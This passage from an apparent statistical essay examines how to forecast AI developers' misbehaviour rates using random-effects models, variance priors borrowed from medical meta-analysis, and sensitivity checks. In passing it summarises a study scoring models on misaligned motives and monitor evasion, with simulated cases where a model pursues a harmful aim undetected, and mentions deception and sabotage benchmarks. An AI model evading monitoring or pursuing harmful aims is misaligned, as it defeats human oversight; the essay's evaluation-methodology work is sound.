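A straight line through the Gemma scores falls by about 0.15 for each tenfold increase in size, while one through the Qwen scores is almost flat. Manek also ran two checks for memorised test questions and found no sign that memorisation explained the results, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen. The Gemma and Llama models are from different generations than those in the original study, so this is not an exact replication. The results are still strong evidence against applying one power law to an untested family, although three families are too few to estimate how much slopes vary.

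Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious forecast in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They also ran 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim, and counted a failure when the model achieved the aim without the monitor detecting it. Across models, the correlation between the combined score and the average failure rate was 0.84.

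That correlation treats each model as one data point, but five of the 13 models are Alibaba's and two are DeepSeek's. The other six providers have one model each, so the data cannot separate a provider's effect from that of its only model. A 95% interval for the correlation would run from 0.54 to 0.95 with 13 independent models, but from about 0.33 to 0.97 with eight independent providers and the same correlation. The score looks promising for ranking these models, but its accuracy for a new developer is much less certain than the correlation suggests.

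Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. The average violation rate ranged from 13.5% for Claude models to 80.7% for Llama models. They fitted a regression on model size and release date for 45 open-weight models from four families, with a random intercept for each family to capture the spread between families. Newer and larger models had lower violation rates, and the estimated variance between families was zero.

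Nakao and Takemoto call that zero "suggestive rather than conclusive" because there were only four families. Their caution is justified, because by the chi-square calculation used earlier, the 95% interval for the standard deviation could reach 16 percentage points even when four families of about 11 models each give an estimate of zero.

Their regression also has no random slope, so it assumes that all families improve at the same rate. Yet they observe that violation rates fell consistently in newer Claude and GPT models but less clearly in Gemini and Qwen. The regression also covers only open-weight models, which makes it a poor basis for forecasting the next generation of Claude, GPT or Gemini, even though it treats differences between families more carefully than the other statistical models here.

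Less formal forecasts often describe a single industry trend. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) states that models become more aligned as they become more capable, though it warns that the improvement is not enough for the higher stakes. That may well be true on average, but an average trend gives little information about the developer most likely to depart from it.

Capability forecasts can understate the same uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates the length of software tasks that frontier models can complete and calculates the forecast's uncertainty by resampling individual models 10,000 times. This treats successive models from one developer as independent. Resampling whole developers would preserve the resemblance between each developer's models, but with so few developers the resulting range would be unreliable.

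Some forecasts avoid the problem because they concern only one model or training programme. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how often a model will take misaligned actions in deployment, using the most extreme results from a smaller set of test questions. Its preferred method had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a log-normal alternative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes other forecasts based on smaller models or partly trained versions of the same model. None of these forecasts requires a value for τ or τ_b when applied to the model or training programme that supplied the data, but applying them to another developer requires both.

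## Bringing in outside information and reporting the sensitivity

Nobody can add frontier developers to the data, so an analyst who wants a narrower range for τ needs information beyond the six measurements. It can come from past evaluations, results for other behaviours at the same companies, or judgements about how far apart developers could plausibly be. Each source depends on assumptions that the analyst cannot check with data from six developers.

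### Variances from past studies

In medicine, Turner and colleagues used the large archive of meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews to derive a prior for the variation between studies. Röver and colleagues report that the prior for log odds ratios in general healthcare is log-normal, where ln τ has mean −1.28 and standard deviation 0.87. The median τ is 0.28 and the 95% quantile is 1.16.

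With this prior and the data from the six invented developers, a seventh developer's rate has a 1.7% probability of exceeding 10% and a 0.04% probability of exceeding 50%. The 1.7% is close to the 1.5% from a half-normal prior with scale 0.5. But Turner's prior describes treatment effects, which usually vary less than the rates in single groups, so it is probably too narrow for developers.

Old estimates of τ are not enough to build such a prior, because they partly reflect how many studies each meta-analysis had. Günhan and colleagues collected estimates from Cochrane analyses of log odds ratios and found a median of 0.00 and a 95% quantile of 1.05. The 95% quantile is close to Turner's, but the median is zero because many estimates fall on the boundary, at τ = 0. Röver and colleagues note that boundary estimates are more common in small meta-analyses.

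Archives also differ most in the large values of τ, which matter most for a risk forecast. For standardised differences between group means, a distribution fitted to Cochrane data has a median of 0.18 and a 95% quantile of 2.43. A collection of 189 estimates from the journal *Psychological Bulletin* has a similar median, 0.20, but a 95% quantile of 0.66. An analyst who doubts that an archive applies can mix its distribution with a heavier-tailed one, as Röver and colleagues suggest.

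### What an archive of AI evaluations would look like

The nearest equivalents in AI are leaderboards, and most of them measure capability. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from a research group at Princeton, publishes results for individual tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from it, covering 54 models and nine benchmarks. Regrouping the models by developer would give only nine estimates of τ, one per benchmark, all for capability.

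The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hardy and colleagues analysed in *AI Cartography*, is much bigger, but it contains many near-copies of a few base models, which make estimates look more precise than they are. A large number of runs can mislead in the same way. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks, but used only three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

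Selection would bias a prior built from these sources, upward in some cases and downward in others. Evaluators have an incentive to publish tests that separate models clearly. Suppose the true τ is the same for every test, each test covers six developers with no measurement error, and evaluators publish only the half of their tests with the larger observed spread. The published variances would then be 48% too high on average. If the developers with the worst safety records declined to take part, however, the prior would put τ too low.

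Selecting harder tasks can also change how far apart models are in log-odds. The Harbor Index, another source in the agent study, reduced more than 6,000 candidate tasks to 82, partly by selecting for difficulty, and we cannot tell from those 82 how much the selection changed the gaps between models. Tests of misbehaviour have the same problem if evaluators keep only the scenarios that provoke bad behaviour from at least one model.

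A more basic difference from medicine is that the same few companies would appear in almost every entry. Cochrane's meta-analyses mostly combine different studies of different treatments. Forty past AI benchmarks might all compare the same six developers, so their variances would be related. Fitting a prior to those variances would be much the same as estimating τ jointly over forty behaviours, and an analyst can calculate how much information that provides.

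### Ten behaviours at the same six developers

Suppose evaluators measure K behaviours at each of J developers without error. Let u_jk be developer j's random effect for behaviour k. Assume that these effects are normal, that they have the same variance τ² for every behaviour, and that a developer's effects on any two behaviours have correlation r. The sample variance for behaviour k is

V_k = Σ_j (u_jk − ū_k)² / (J − 1),

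where ū_k is the average over developers. Its variance is 2τ⁴/(J − 1).

The squares of two normal variables with mean zero, variance τ² and correlation r have covariance 2r²τ⁴. The covariance between V_k and V_l, for two different behaviours, is therefore 2r²τ⁴/(J − 1). Averaging all K sample variances gives an estimate of τ² whose own variance is

[2τ⁴ / (K(J − 1))] × [1 + (K − 1)r²].

An estimate of τ² with ν degrees of freedom has variance 2τ⁴/ν. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective degrees of freedom:

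ν = K(J − 1) / (1 + (K − 1)r²).

The table applies this to six developers and ten behaviours. Its last column uses the chi-square interval from earlier, which is only approximate for correlated behaviours.

| Correlation r | Effective degrees of freedom | Independent developers that would give as much | 95% limits, as multiples of the estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 51 | 0.84 to 1.24 |
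| 0.3 | 28 | 29 | 0.79 to 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 16 | 0.74 to 1.54 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 10 | 0.69 to 1.81 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.62 to 2.45 |

If developers that deceive users more also tend to sabotage tasks more, r is high and the ten benchmarks add little. As K increases, ν approaches (J − 1)/r², so at r = 0.7, going from ten behaviours to a hundred would raise ν only from 9.2 to 10.1. Negative correlations reduce the information as much as positive ones of the same size, because the formula depends on r². If the correlation differs between pairs of behaviours, the average of the squared correlations replaces r².

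Hardy and colleagues provide some evidence about r for capability. On the log-odds scale, they estimated a standard deviation of 0.78 for differences between models that persist across agent benchmarks, and 0.52 for differences specific to one benchmark. Together these imply that r is 0.78²/(0.78² + 0.52²), or about 0.69. With that correlation, nine benchmarks at six developers would be worth about nine degrees of freedom. But the rank correlation between models' raw scores varied widely across pairs of benchmarks, from −0.40 for a web-research test and a software-engineering test to +0.59 for a data-science test and an airline customer-service test.

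The figure of 0.69 may not apply to misbehaviour, and it describes models rather than developers. Estimating r from six developers is also unreliable. Even when the true correlation is zero, the squared sample correlation averages 1/(J − 1), or 0.2 for J = 6, which would suggest an r of about 0.45. Using that value in the formula would make the extra behaviours seem less informative than they are.

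Joint estimation also assumes that τ is the same for every behaviour. Suppose τ is 0.5 for nine behaviours and 1.5 for the tenth. The average variance corresponds to a τ of 0.67. If the average developer's rate is 1.8%, using 0.67 for the tenth behaviour gives a 0.4% probability that a new developer exceeds 10%, when the correct probability is 11%. Gelman's shared prior lets each behaviour have its own τ but still pulls an unusually large τ toward the others. The method is therefore safest for behaviours typical of the set, but forecasters often worry most about an unusual one.

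### Judging how far apart developers could be

For choosing a prior when data are scarce, Röver and colleagues suggest asking what differences between groups are plausible on the measurement scale, how large other known effects are, how much information a single observation carries, and whether relevant outside data exist. They then turn the answers into quantiles for τ or for the groups' true values.

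Few people have intuitions about a standard deviation of log-odds, but it is easier to compare two developers. For a pair drawn at random from the common distribution, the median difference in log-odds is 0.95τ. An evaluator can therefore say how much higher the odds of misbehaviour would typically be at the worse of the two, and convert the answer:

| Typical ratio of odds between two developers | τ |
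|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 2.41 |

A second approach uses the full range of plausible rates. Suppose an evaluator is confident that every frontier developer's rate lies between 0.1% and 10%, a span of 4.7 in log-odds. If developers were spread evenly over that span, τ would be 1.4. The largest possible τ, with half the developers at each end, would be 2.4. For a rare behaviour, rates spread evenly between zero and a small maximum have a standard deviation of about 1 in log-odds, whether the maximum is 2% or 10%.

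The evaluator could also consider how many tests of a new developer's own model would be as informative as perfect knowledge of an unlimited number of other developers. If the answer is n and the typical rate is 1.8%, τ is about 7.5/√n, so 100 tests correspond to a τ of 0.75 and 25 tests to 1.5. An evaluator whose answers to these questions imply very different values of τ probably does not have a firm opinion about it and should use a wider prior.

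The same judgement can lead to quite different priors. Two teams cited by Röver and colleagues started from the idea that a study's effect should lie within a factor of two of the average. Prevost and colleagues treated the corresponding τ of 0.35 as an extreme case, so they chose a half-normal prior with scale 0.18, which gives a 5% chance of a larger τ. Dias and colleagues chose a scale of 0.32 so that the range would contain 95% of effects after averaging over the prior.

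Suppose evaluators judge that developers' rates lie within a factor of ten of the average, measured in odds. The first method converts this judgement to a half-normal scale of 0.60, and the second converts it to a scale of 1.06. The probability that a seventh developer's rate exceeds 10% is then 2.0% under the first method and 3.8% under the second. Evaluators should therefore record both the judgement and how they converted it. They should also make the judgement before seeing the results, since otherwise the same six measurements would influence both the prior and the likelihood.

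### Default priors in published AI analyses

Published analyses of AI evaluations seldom choose a variance prior this carefully. Hardy and colleagues report that, in the agent-leaderboard study, they gave every group-level standard deviation the default prior of their software package, brms, which is a half-t with three degrees of freedom and scale 2.5. They describe it as "concentrated near modest latent-scale heterogeneity", but on the log-odds scale its median is 1.9, and 14% of its probability lies above 5.

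This prior probably made little difference to the estimated spread among 54 models, but it matters more for factors with few levels. The standard deviation between the 13 scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74. For the six invented developers, the same default prior would give a new developer a 5.6% probability of exceeding 10% and a 0.46% probability of exceeding 50%. A regulator that allows at most a 5% probability of exceeding 10% would object to the developer because of the software's default prior.

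Their results for GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks with only two scaffolds in the data, show how poorly a default prior can work when there are very few groups. Scaffolds accounted for 4% of the variance in outcomes in a linear model fitted by REML, but 47% in the Bayesian version. In the logistic models, the figures were 3% and 19%. The prior is the likely reason for the large gap between the linear models. Hardy and colleagues say they kept the same settings for the linear model, so the prior's scale was apparently still 2.5, even though the outcome was either 0 or 1 and its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5.

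They also refitted their models after removing one benchmark or one AI model at a time, and they compared five estimation methods. These are useful checks, but the analysis has no term for developers, and when it leaves out one model, others from the same company remain. *OpenGameEval* varied the priors on its tasks but not on its four model families, and Hardy's study of automated scoring did not separate the effect of the priors from that of removing boundary estimates. These checks therefore don't show how much the prior on τ would matter in an analysis of developers.

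### Showing how much the prior matters

The simplest check is to repeat the forecast with several priors, ordered from narrow to wide. Röver and colleagues explain that if one prior gives more weight to large values of τ than another throughout its range, the posteriors generally have the same order. The probability of exceeding a threshold well above the average rate therefore rises steadily with the prior's scale.

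The next table does this for the six invented developers, using half-normal priors. The second column gives the factor within which 95% of developers' odds would lie, relative to the average developer's odds, based on the prior alone.

| Prior scale | Factor in odds, before the data | New developer above 10% | New developer above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009% |
| 0.71 | 4.7 | 2.5% | 0.04% |
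| 1 | 8.9 | 3.6% | 0.12% |
| 1.41 | 22 | 4.6% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 79 | 5.3% | 0.38% |

Because the probabilities rise steadily with the prior's scale, each decision changes at a single scale. For a regulator who objects when the probability of exceeding 10% is above 5%, that scale is about 1.7. Anyone who thinks 1.7 is too wide can accept the developer without choosing an exact prior. If the regulator's limit is instead a 0.1% probability of exceeding 50%, the decision changes at a scale of 0.93, close to the scale of 1 that many analysts would choose. The second decision is much less secure, which is easier to see from the two scales than from the probabilities.

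#### Power-scaling

Power-scaling is a more general way to test a prior. The analyst raises the prior density to a power α, rescales it so that the total probability is 1, and checks how much the forecast changes. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. For a half-normal prior, this divides the scale by √α, so the table above also shows what happens when the middle prior is raised to the powers 4, 2, 1, ½ and ¼. Moving from α = 2 to α = ½ nearly doubles the probability of exceeding 10% and multiplies the probability of exceeding 50% by almost six.

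The analyst should apply the power only to the prior on τ. The distribution N(μ, τ²) of developers' true log-odds is also formally a prior, but raising it to a power would change the model of how developers differ. Power-scaling also fails for a uniform prior, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant. The check would therefore show no sensitivity to the uniform prior, which gives the highest forecast of those compared earlier.

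#### Plotting the prior with the posterior

Röver and colleagues plot the prior and posterior for τ together in seven medical examples. In some, including one with only two studies of liver-transplant patients, the two curves are almost the same, so readers can see that the data added very little information about τ. Any forecast based on a handful of developers should include such a plot.

Differences between the prior and posterior at large τ matter for extreme risks but are hard to see on an ordinary plot, because both curves are close to zero there. Reporting tail probabilities as well makes them visible. With a half-normal prior of scale 1, the six invented measurements reduce the probability that τ exceeds 2 from 4.6% to 0.6%. With a scale of 0.5, they reduce it from 0.006% to 0.002%. In the second case, the prior already made a τ above 2 very unlikely, so the low posterior probability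 mostly reflects the prior rather than evidence from the measurements.

#### Leaving out one developer

A forecast can also depend heavily on a single developer. The table shows the results of repeating the analysis with each developer removed in turn, using the half-normal prior with scale 1.

| Developer left out | REML estimate of τ | New developer above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 3.6% |
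| A | 0.57 | 3.5% |
| B | 0.81 | 5.4% |
| C | 0.86 | 5.4% |
| D | 0.86 | 4.9% |
| E | 0.81 | 3.8% |
| F | 0.57 | 1.6% |

Removing Developer F, which had the highest rate, more than halves the risk. Less obviously, removing either Developer B or Developer C alone, both with below-average rates, raises the probability above 5%. The average is then higher, the remaining developers look more spread out, and there is one fewer data point to rule out a large τ. Testing only the removal of the worst developer would miss this increase.

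### Whether to publish a single probability

Röver and colleagues recommend comparing ordered priors but warn against routinely running many analyses, because different answers can create needless ambiguity and "flip-flopping" conclusions. They prefer that analysts specify the analysis in advance and put any real uncertainty about τ into one prior, such as a mixture. Analysts must then be willing to rely on the result even when the data add little. Regulators have a particular reason to want a standard prior, since it prevents arguments after the results are known. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, has been examining its past reports with the aim of setting one.

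A regulator also has to make a decision based on the analysis. If the result is a range from 1.5% to 5.3%, a developer could quote the lower end and its critics the upper end, and neither would be misreporting the analysis.

The case against reporting a single number is that it presents the analyst's choice of prior as if it were a finding about developers. Two competent analysts could register different priors in advance and publish forecasts of 1.5% and 5.3% from the same six measurements. Using a mixture of priors does not remove the problem, because the forecast still depends on the initial weights. If an analyst gives equal weight to half-normal priors with scales of 0.5, 1 and 2, the weights after the data are 32%, 40% and 29%, so the measurements barely distinguish between the three. The combined forecast under that equal weighting is 3.4% for exceeding 10% and 0.16% for exceeding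 50%.

Both positions are reasonable, and the better choice depends on the threshold. At 10%, an analyst can defensibly report a single probability from a prior registered in advance, if they also report the scale at which the decision would change. At 50%, the forecasts from those three priors differ by a factor of about 40, and publishing only the combined 0.16% would overstate what is known, so an analyst should report a range and state which prior produces each end.
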